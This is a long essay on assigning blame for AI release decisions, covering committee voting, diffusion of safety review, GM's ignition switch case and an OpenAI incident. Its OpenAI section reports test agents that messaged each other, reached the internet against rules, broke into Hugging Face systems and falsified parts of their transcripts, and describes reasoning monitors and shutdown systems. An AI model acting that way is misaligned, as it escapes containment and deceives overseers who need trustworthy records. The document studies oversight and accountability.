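It seems wrong for an adviser to escape responsibility because the chief executive was reckless enough to ignore advice. The degree of blame partly corrects this. An adviser who thought there was an even chance that the chief executive would listen still bears half the blame she would have borne if she had been sure of it. Having advisers doesn't lower the chief executive's score, since the chief executive and an adviser can both score 1 for the same release.

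Judging the director who could have reversed the decision requires deciding whose failures to act count. Outsiders also did nothing, but they had no power to withdraw the model, whereas the directors had both that power and a duty to supervise. In the invented company, the directors could have asked about the shortened tests when they learned of the release. If they had no reason to suspect a problem, they bear little blame, though they could bear more if there were questions they should have asked anyway.

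The effect of abstaining depends on the voting rule. When the board approves a release 4–3 with two abstentions, either abstainer could have defeated it by voting no and forcing a tie, so each is as pivotal as the four who approved. If the rules require five yes votes out of nine, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The reason for abstaining also matters. A director who abstains because she owns shares in a competitor has no reasonable alternative, but one who abstains so that the release can pass without her name on it has taken part in the decision.

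A member who dissents has the best defence, but it isn't complete. Braham and van Hees point out that someone who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it if the vote might not have happened had she not agreed to join the committee. For example, the committee might have needed her attendance to reach a quorum.

When there are more than two options, even someone who votes against a full release can be responsible for it. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, argues that people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Suppose four directors vote for full release, three for limited release and two for no release, and the option with the most votes wins. If the two who voted for no release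 could see that it had little chance of winning, they are in the same position as the Nader voters.

For Kutz and Lawson, what the dissenter does after the vote matters most. If she helps to prepare the launch, she knowingly takes part in it. If she stays only to oppose the next risky release, it is much harder to call her complicit, and resigning might hand her seat to someone who would vote yes. But her presence may also make outsiders trust a committee that regularly ignores her, in which case she has a reason to leave or to make her objection known. (The legal effect of her dissent is a separate matter.)

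### When no individual seems responsible

Pettit bases his "problem of no hands" on the case of the employees who vote, question by question, for a safety device that none of them wants to pay for. In his version, the spouses of the worse-off workers complain about the lost pay, and he concludes that they can blame only the group. He worries that if nobody could be blamed in such cases, people would have an incentive to organise so that they could profit without being held responsible for the harm. List also develops an account of group responsibility from his work with Pettit on groups as agents.

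Critics object that this frees the members from blame. Braham and van Hees cite the Bhopal gas leak, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and argue that finding no individual responsible would excuse culpable managers.

Braham and van Hees think Pettit's conclusion depends on whether members may vote against their own beliefs. Each employee in Pettit's example could have avoided contributing to the plan by voting no on all three questions. If that was acceptable, all of them are responsible. If it wasn't, none of them had a reasonable alternative, and Pettit is right that there is a gap in responsibility. Braham and van Hees are more willing to accept insincere voting when members disagree about values or interests than when they give expert opinions on facts. A release committee usually votes on facts, such as whether the safeguards work,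 so its members have some claim to the excuse that they had no reasonable alternative.

But these members can usually still object once they hear the vote totals. A gap in responsibility arises only if a member must answer honestly and has no effective way to object.

Braham and van Hees mention an objection from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, who argues that people can also be responsible for their mistaken beliefs. If the model did harm because its safeguards were too weak, two of the three members had mistakenly voted that the safeguards were strong enough. Duijf and Van De Putte note that this one type of case is central to both sides' arguments, so the dispute may reveal little about other kinds of group decision.

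Braham and van Hees accept that gaps can arise in two other ways. First, everyone involved may have a justified but false belief, for example if a company's reviewers all received the same convincingly forged test results. They consider such gaps unlikely in committees. Second, people may fail to coordinate. Two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place may go to different places, and neither is responsible for their failure to meet. Two safety teams that can't consult each other might likewise both run the same extra test and leave another undone, though the people who kept them from consulting might still be at fault.

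Braham and van Hees also prove that, with at least three possible outcomes, a group can rule out both gaps in responsibility and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome. Fragmentation means that people are responsible for different features of the same result. For example, if the board chooses full release, a director who voted for limited release may be responsible for the model going out at all, while those who voted for full release are also responsible for the lack of limits. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps, although it gives people more room to argue about who is most to blame.

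### Whom people blame in experiments

Public blame doesn't always follow these theories. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to assign a strong causal role to an AI system's developer, which reduced the role they assigned to its user. The public might therefore blame the company heavily for the hospital attacks, even though a gang carried them out.

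Economists have studied how people divide blame by letting those who lose from a decision punish the people who made it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to herself and a partner and one each to the other two. She could also let her partner choose. One of the other two could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

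First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they let their partners choose and the partners picked the unfair split, the first players lost only 1.31 points and the partners lost 3.96. Handing over the choice removed most of the first players' punishment, even though they could have guaranteed a fair result.

Many participants seem to have expected this. When they could be punished, 56% handed over the choice, compared with 17% when they could not. Handing it over also earned more, with an expected 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other participants played the game ten times, the pattern of punishment stayed the same throughout, and the share handing over the choice rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

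In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die instead of her partner. If the die produced the unfair split, she lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when she chose it herself. A chief executive who attributes a release to test scores may therefore escape less blame than one who attributes it to a colleague, though test scores, unlike a die, contain information about the danger.

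A chief executive may find it hard to shift blame onto a subordinate. Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes a study in which a boss received considerably more blame than an employee for the bad effects of their actions. People also consider who made the decisions when they assign responsibility. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read about an oil spill and judged the company that had made the decisions about a faulty rig more responsible than the one that had installed it.

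Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy studied majority votes in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2014 working paper, published as an article in 2015). Half of the 144 participants were voters. In groups of three, they voted publicly, one after another, on whether to give everyone five points or to take nine each and leave three other people with one each. If the vote produced the unfair result, one of the losers could punish the voters.

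| Voter, after an unfair result | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Cast the pivotal vote for the unfair split | 2.12 |
| Voted for it earlier, while the result was still open | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the result was settled | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

Voters for the unfair split were punished less when the vote was unanimous, losing an average of 1.40 points each after a 3–0 vote and 2.00 after a 2–1 vote. This 30% reduction is smaller than the halving in Chockler and Halpern's scores. The total punishment for all three voters was about the same in both cases, a little over four points. People may have felt that there was a fixed amount of blame to share, but the limit of seven points could also explain the similar totals.

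The extra punishment for the pivotal voter is less certain. When the pivotal voter went last, they were clearly punished more than the other voter who had helped to decide the result, but otherwise the difference was not clear. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) failed to reproduce the extra punishment, and found that punishment depended on how unkind a person's choice was.

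In *Blame and praise*, Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025) found that participants punished pivotal voters more than others in groups of five. Pivotal voters for an unfair result lost 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 for the first person to vote for it and 0.99 for the second. But the difference disappeared when participants could also reward voters, and how someone had voted explained punishment better than whether the vote was pivotal.

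Bhatia and colleagues found that people who voted first were not punished more. By contrast, *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* reports four experiments, with 1,777 people, in which participants blamed whoever had started a chain of harmful actions. The experiments studied behaviour that spreads from person to person, which may be closer to a company copying a competitor's risky release than to a committee vote.

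Some voters tried to avoid the blame for casting the deciding vote. Bartling and colleagues identified 43 people who consistently chose the unfair split when they voted last and their vote decided the result. When the same people voted second, after one vote for the unfair split, nine of them (21%) voted against it and left the decision to the third voter. Voting against it also earned more points on average (7.75 compared with 7.10).

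When a committee votes aloud in turn, a member who wants a risky release can vote no early, appear in the minutes as a dissenter and rely on a colleague to pass the motion. Having members write down their votes before anyone speaks would prevent this.

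## When safety review is spread across many teams

Individual contributions to a safety review are usually harder for an outsider to compare than votes, because reviewers don't all answer the same question. In the invented company, all four review teams could answer their own questions correctly and the release could still be a disaster, because nobody had asked any of them whether the model as a whole was safe.

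When safety review is spread across many teams, an investigator has to find out who failed to do something. This is harder than finding out who did something, such as vote for release, because a check that nobody made leaves no trace. Before blaming a team for missing a fault, the investigator must show that looking for it was that team's job and that the team would have found it if it had looked. If the company never wrote down where each team's job ended, the question of whose job it was may have no answer.

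Dividing the work also separates facts that are alarming only in combination. The hacking team might know that the model uses ordinary hacking tools well once somebody sets them up, while the conduct team knows that it will work on a task for days without supervision. Anyone who knew both would worry about the kind of attack that shut down the hospitals.

### Gaps that nobody owns

Companies usually divide safety work by subject, so a danger that spans more than one subject may be nobody's responsibility. Several people may still notice it. Any of them could raise it, but that would mean an awkward meeting or a week's extra work, so each would prefer that a colleague do it.

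The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *N* people gains *b* if at least one of them speaks up, and anyone who speaks up loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Suppose each stays silent with probability *q*. Speaking up is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent is worth *b* unless all the others are silent too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. People will choose between the two at random only if both are worth the same, which requires *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody speaks up is then *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). The table shows the results when *c* is a tenth of *b*.

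| People who noticed the fault | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 63% | 6.3% |
| 12 | 81% | 8.1% |

Each extra person makes the others less willing to speak, and in this model that more than cancels the benefit of the extra voice.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't necessarily make it more likely that nobody will raise a concern. However, the participants knew exactly what was at stake, whereas a reviewer who suspects a gap in the review has to judge whether it is real, and may take other teams' silence as evidence that it isn't.

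Reducing the burden of speaking up helps a great deal. If it falls from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth, the chance that six people all stay silent falls from 6.3% to 0.4%. The game also has solutions in which nobody has to guess what the others will do. If everyone knows that one person will speak up, the rest can stay silent, and she will speak because she knows that nobody else will. A company can arrange this by making one person responsible for gaps between the teams' reviews.

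The people who kept quiet can't say, as members of a unanimous board can, that they couldn't have changed the outcome alone. When six people all keep quiet about a fault that any one of them could have exposed, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/5 for each approver in a 9–0 vote.

### When each reviewer relies on the other

Overlapping checks between teams can protect against gaps, but they can also make review worse if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both relax and each misses 40%, still independently, together they miss 16%, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

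Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss 1%, if their misses are independent. Even if both relax because someone else is also checking, they do better than one careful reviewer as long as each misses fewer than about 32% of faults, the square root of 10%. So a second check is usually worth having, but the company risks relying on the 1% figure. If each reviewer's miss rate doubles to 20%, the pair misses 4% of faults, four times what the company expects.

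Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this kind of relaxation in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a small experiment in which people inspected circuit boards for faults. Some worked alone, and others checked boards on which a robot had already marked most of the faults. By the end of the task, those working after the robot caught fewer of the faults it had missed than those working alone did. They had learned, correctly, that the robot was reliable, and had stopped looking as hard.

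Two reviewers who use the same test data may make the same mistakes, even if neither relaxes. If all their mistakes are the same, the pair still misses 10%.

After an accident, each team may have a document that assigns responsibility to the other. The conduct team wrote that the hacking team would cover attacks with outside tools, and the hacking team assumed that the conduct team would cover long unsupervised attacks. Both assumptions could have been reasonable. Whether either team was at fault depends on whether it should have asked the other. That is much easier to demand than a second month of tests, because asking takes only a five-minute conversation.

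### Warnings that fade and approvals that grow

Suppose a programme manager shortened the hacking team's note about its missing test to "no serious danger found, with some limits on coverage", and an assistant preparing slides for the committee then wrote "Hacking: no serious danger". Neither lied, and each removed only a few words. If each of four such rewrites has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, it reaches the committee only 41% of the time.

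Investigators can handle this better than a true gap, because the drafts usually survive. The person most clearly at fault is whoever had both the warning and the shorter version and could see that the meaning had changed, which in the invented company means the chair.

People can also mistake a narrow approval for a broad one. For example, a lawyer signs to confirm that a feature breaks no law, and a product manager later counts her signature as agreement that the feature is safe.

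Meta provides a possible example. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. It allowed them to hold romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been an error.

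Three departments had approved the rules, but an outsider can't tell what each had agreed to. The lawyers may have considered only whether the rules were legal. The engineers may have checked that the people training the chatbots could apply them. Someone may have approved all 200 pages after reading only those about their own work. If nobody was asked to judge whether the rules were right for children, the error was the company's failure to ask. If somebody was asked and agreed that they were, that person should explain why. Calling the passages an error doesn't show which of these happened.

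### The ignition switch at General Motors

All four failures occurred together at the American carmaker General Motors (GM). In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull it out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, more than a decade after the first of them went on sale. It then linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

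GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that a single engineer had made the original mistake by approving a switch far below GM's own specification. Many people contributed to the long delay that followed.

GM's engineers knew early on that the cars could stall. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they treated the fault as an annoyance. GM classified it as a "customer convenience issue", according to an opinion article in Time by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, so the committees debated whether a repair was worth the money. Even a reasonable answer to that question was useless, because the committees should have been reviewing the fault as a safety defect.

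One of those committees, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, existed partly to prevent this. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that it included engineers from across the vehicle's systems because they were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another. On 1 March 2005 the committee received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Meanwhile GM had advised dealers to suggest that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. GM had given the job of finding gaps to the committee as a whole, and nobody on it connected the switch problem with the airbags.

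Later investigators relied on other people's information. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. The investigators could not understand why newer cars had so many fewer accidents when the switch was supposedly identical. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed it. GM learned the truth in 2013, when an expert working for a law firm that was suing the company compared switches from different years, which anyone at GM could have done.

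Warnings also failed to reach the people who could act. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that courts might punish the company for failing to fix the problem. GM divided its own lawyers into a safety group and a lawsuit group, and ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, notes that both had members on the committees that settled claims. Even after the 2013 discovery, nobody immediately told the recall committee about the deaths, and it waited several more months, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas found that top officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew few details about the switch (Insurance Journal, 2014).

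The committees kept few minutes, and some employees told the investigators that they took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. Employees also had a "GM salute", in which they crossed their arms and pointed at other people. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable", according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

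Minutes are less useful than they seem when a committee agrees to a repair but nobody takes responsibility for it. A record of the agreement would mislead readers unless it also named the person who was to carry out the repair and gave a date.

Valukas identified individuals, which supports Thompson's view that investigators can go further than they usually do. But his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, with the company's full cooperation. GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others, none of them top executives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*.

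The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputed the account given by Valukas, who chaired a law firm that regularly worked for GM. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) argued that he had left out material showing that GM's highest levels of management considered stalling a safety defect. If the group is right, the executives can't blame the committees for failing to tell them how serious stalling was. A confusing structure may be a real cause of failure, but it is also a convenient explanation for the people who run the company, because it shifts the blame away from them.

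### Who owned containment and monitoring at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a hacking test, not a release decision, but companies rely on the same kinds of teams to notice and report problems when planning a release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that people at the company had seen parts of the problem for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened |
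|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | It saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an alert | They traced unusual activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after an outage | They found that an important internal service had been compromised, took it offline and repaired it |
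| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Security staff, after another alert | They stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in |

In May, another team saw the agents sharing messages, but the leaders handling the July outage either did not know about this or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

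The decision on 27 June may have looked sensible to the people who made it. A security team that finds suspicious activity first looks for an intruder, so it would be reassured to trace the activity to the company's own test. The same discovery would worry a researcher who studies whether models stay within their limits. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need several kinds of specialist.

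OpenAI also had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It was already using them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Presumably one group looked after the monitors and another ran the tests, but OpenAI has not named anyone whose job was to make sure the monitors covered the tests.

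The written rules did little to settle whose concern the model was. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, when the risk is that they get around human oversight. The model mainly responsible was experimental, and OpenAI never intended to release it. An employee reading the framework in June could reasonably have wondered whether it applied to this model.

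Outsiders know little more about who was responsible. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The story of which staff knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders". (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs and broke its own policies.)

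The SSC oversaw OpenAI's review, according to the company's first announcement of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The committee's members can impose consequences, but they were also responsible for overseeing safety before the incident, so they are badly placed to judge whether their own oversight was good enough. METR wants AI companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To help attribute responsibility, these investigations would need to cover staff decisions as well as the models' behaviour.

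OpenAI has promised clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, someone had to make the case for stopping. The power to approve a restart matters just as much. OpenAI resumed the tests only two days after its staff found a serious compromise, and it has not named the person who approved the restart.

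OpenAI probably isn't unusual in this. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the break-in, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, writes that the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement reported to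 Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety.

The two accounts disagree about whether the team survives, but they agree that the work is divided by subject. This division makes it easier to attribute responsibility. If OpenAI badly underestimates a model's biological dangers, there is a particular leader to ask, whereas members of a single large team could all have blamed one another. Specialists who sit with the people building the models may also learn about problems sooner.

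A danger that spans several teams' subjects is harder to assign to anyone. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, since all the leaders report to her. Whether that is enough depends on whether looking for gaps is part of her job, with time and staff for it, or is only assumed from her position. GM also had people whose positions should have let them see the whole problem, but they did not.

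### Checks that no person made

AI systems now do some of these checks. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features. Human reviewers had previously had to approve most changes before release. Now a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements that the team itself would confirm it had met. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex problems. Internal documents that NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

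OpenAI relies on automated tests so that its reviews can keep up with frequent model updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It has since built a system, Control Room, that can stop a model anywhere in its research computers within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that another AI model monitors each of the most advanced models during training and can trigger a stop itself. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

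Letting an automated system stop work on a model is much less worrying than letting it approve the model. A false alarm wastes some computing time, but a person can investigate and restart the work, whereas a mistaken approval may put an unsafe model in front of millions of users before anyone looks at it. Restarting after an automatic stop is also an approval, so a named person should make that decision.

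If an automated check approves a harmful feature, the software can't be held accountable. It can't be dismissed or fined, and any explanation it produces may not describe what led to the decision. But someone chose to replace a human reviewer with it, someone set the level of risk at which a person must review a feature, and a product manager filled in the questionnaire. The manager is to blame if she gave false answers. If she answered honestly and the system misjudged her answers, the person to question is whoever decided the system was good enough. That person should know how often it fails and on what kinds of cases.

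An automated reviewer may have no one officially responsible for it. A company might build it in one team, adopt it in a second and update it in a third, which recreates the problem of many hands within a single check. The company can prevent this by giving each automated check an owner. The owner must approve any changes to the check and regularly have people re-examine a sample of its approvals. The owner can't review every case and shouldn't be blamed for each mistake, but can fairly be blamed for not noticing a pattern of mistakes.

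People also relax their standards at least as much with an automated reviewer as with a human colleague. A product team that receives an instant approval has a good reason to stop thinking about risk, much like the inspectors who worked after the robot. Adding a second AI reviewer may achieve little if the company built both from the same model, because they are likely to miss the same faults.

Software can keep far better records than GM's committees did. Control Room gives every research task its own identifier, and a company can rerun an automated check on the same information to see what it would have decided. This helps only if nobody can alter the records. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI has since recommended storing such transcripts where neither models nor staff can edit them, according to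 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### A map of every check

To make attribution possible, a company can draw up a map of its safety checks before a release. The map lists one person, not a team, as the owner of each check, and describes what the check covers and leaves out. It also lists another person who is responsible for everything the checks leave out. In the invented company, part of the map might have looked like this.

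| Check | Owner | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Head of the hacking team | The model by itself, tested for ten days | The model combined with ordinary hacking tools |
| Unsupervised conduct | Head of the conduct team | Tasks lasting up to one day | Longer tasks |
| Automated misuse filter | The engineer who approves changes to it | Requests in English | Requests in other languages |
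| Gaps between the checks | A deputy to the head of safety | Everything in the last column | Dangers that nobody has thought of |

This map would have put the missing test in a table that the whole committee saw, instead of on page 19. The deputy would have had to arrange the test, persuade another team to do it, or write down that the company was going ahead without it. If she had done none of these, an investigator could have found that out in an afternoon. She would also have had no reason to wait for somebody else to speak up, because everyone else would have been relying on her.

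Some AI companies already produce documents that could serve as a starting point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying only to a given context, so a safety case has to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that rewards a model for its results. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, and its guidelines don't cover release. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. But a safety case is organised by argument, so unless the company adds names, it can show which claim turned out to be false without showing who was supposed to check it.

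These companies change their models and teams so often that a map can go out of date within weeks. Anyone who changes a check should therefore have to update its entry before the change takes effect. The map also can't list dangers that nobody has imagined, and it would be unfair to blame the deputy for missing one unless a competent person in her job would have thought of it. Some owners will write long lists of exclusions to protect themselves. These lists are a nuisance, but the deputy can use them to see what a check misses, and to recognize a poor check when its owner excludes half the subject.

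The greater risk is that the map will be used to scapegoat people with little power. An owner who has no authority to demand more time and no way to reach the decision-makers can only record the problems in advance. So each entry should also name whoever set the limits on the check. The entry for the hacking tests would name both the head of the team, who recorded what she had left out, and the chief executive, who gave her ten days.

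## What recorded votes and signatures change

A map of checks shows who was supposed to look for each danger, but not what the people who approved the release knew or whether they agreed. A recorded vote provides some of that missing information by listing how each named member voted and, preferably, why. A signature does the same for one person's part of a release.

In the invented company, each of the four members who voted yes would have had to write a reason beside their name. Someone who had read only the summary might have hesitated before writing that the tests were adequate. The record would also have kept the fifth member's objection in her own words, so nobody could have shortened it on the way to the chief executive. The board could have used the record to check exactly what the committee had approved, including the model version, the safeguards and the customers. The best-known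 disputes about OpenAI's releases were about what exactly had been approved.

It is much less certain that putting their name to something makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, reported that people cheated less when they signed a form before filling it in than after. The same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data for one of its experiments. The disputed result was about when people sign, not whether they sign, but its failure is a reason not to expect much from signing itself. A signature is more useful for what other people can do with it later.

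### When silence counts as agreement

American company law already gives the record legal weight. More than half of the states base their company law on a template called the Model Business Corporation Act. Under section 8.24 of the act, a director who is present when the board acts counts as having agreed unless she objects at the start to holding the meeting, has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who votes yes loses the right to dissent.

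A director could therefore argue against a release, abstain, and still count as having agreed if the minutes recorded only that the motion passed. The rule makes silence risky, which is useful when directors would otherwise keep their doubts to themselves.

Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, has a narrower rule. Section 174 of its corporation law makes directors personally liable if they wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend or an unlawful purchase of the company's own shares. A director who dissented or was absent can avoid liability by having her dissent entered in the minutes, either at the time or as soon as she learns of the decision. The rule doesn't cover the release of a product. Minutes are still useful evidence for a Delaware director who opposed a release, but no statute presumes that she agreed if the minutes don't record her opposition.

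Both rules apply to directors. Members of a management committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), have no similar rule unless their company writes one. The company could state in one sentence that anyone present who doesn't record a dissent counts as having agreed.

### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on how committees behave when their discussions are made public comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. For years its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Most members didn't know that the staff also kept full transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee disclosed that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them, eventually settling on a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay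 private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used a program to identify the topics of the committee's discussions under Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006. They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build. After 1993 the newcomers seemed better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But when it discussed what to do, they spoke less often and asked fewer questions.

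Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up the topics a member raised. The newcomers became more influential, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the loss of debate. They did not measure whether the committee set interest rates better.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) found a less favourable result in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whenever a member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members voiced disagreement less often after they learned that the public would read their words.

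The committee was already publishing its members' votes and the dissenters' reasons before 1993, when everything else they said was exposed too. The loss of open disagreement is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing a release committee's whole discussion than against recording its votes. The benefit may not carry over to votes either, since the newcomers could show how well they had prepared only because outsiders would eventually read what they had said.

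### Why an exposed committee may present a united front

Economists have an explanation for why experts hide their disagreements. Suppose half of all experts are good and always right, while the other half guess and are right half the time. Outsiders can't tell which is which, and they never learn whether a decision was correct. If two experts agree in public, outsiders should raise their estimate of the chance that each is good from 50% to 60%, because good experts always agree. If they disagree, at least one is a guesser, and the estimate for each falls to 33%. Both experts therefore look better if they settle their differences before speaking publicly.

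Visser and Swank (2007) develop this idea in *On Committees of Experts*, where members care about both making the right decision and seeming well informed. Such committees show a united front. They also favor the decision outsiders don't expect too heavily, because an unexpected decision suggests that the members had strong evidence. A committee like this would hold back too often when everyone expects a company to release its next model, and release too often when everyone expects a delay.

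In a later paper, *Is Transparency to No Avail?* (2013), Swank and Visser show how pressure to open up a meeting can lead its members to meet beforehand and agree on a decision, which the official meeting then ratifies. Members of a release committee might do this without thinking it wrong. The chair would call each member the day before to "see where people are", and the record would show a unanimous vote after eight minutes of discussion.

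Publishing individual votes could lead to more releases. In *Decision Making in Committees*, Gilat Levy (2007) analyses committee members who want to appear competent. When individual votes are secret, members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a large majority, for example, they vote against reforms more often. Publishing votes weakens that tendency, so a committee that needs a large majority to approve a release might approve more of them if its votes were public. In Levy's model, secrecy combined with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than openness.

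These are models of people who want to look competent, and a committee member who fears a disaster may care about other things. But the models have some experimental support. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018), participants who were rewarded for appearing competent discussed a question and voted on it under different degrees of openness. Openness made them worse at combining what they knew, although they shared more than the theory predicted.

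### What minutes from Israel and votes from China show

Boards seldom record disagreement even when the public can't read their minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied detailed minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government owned a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and managers presented a single option on 99% of issues. Directors did ask for more information on 8% of issues.

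At that rate, a board that considers 40 issues a year would record about one disagreement with its chief executive. An investigator can therefore learn very little from a unanimous vote for release alone. The directors may have been convinced, may have settled the matter beforehand, or may have had no other option. Recording the alternatives would help distinguish these cases, because a vote for full release means more if the directors could also have chosen a limited release.

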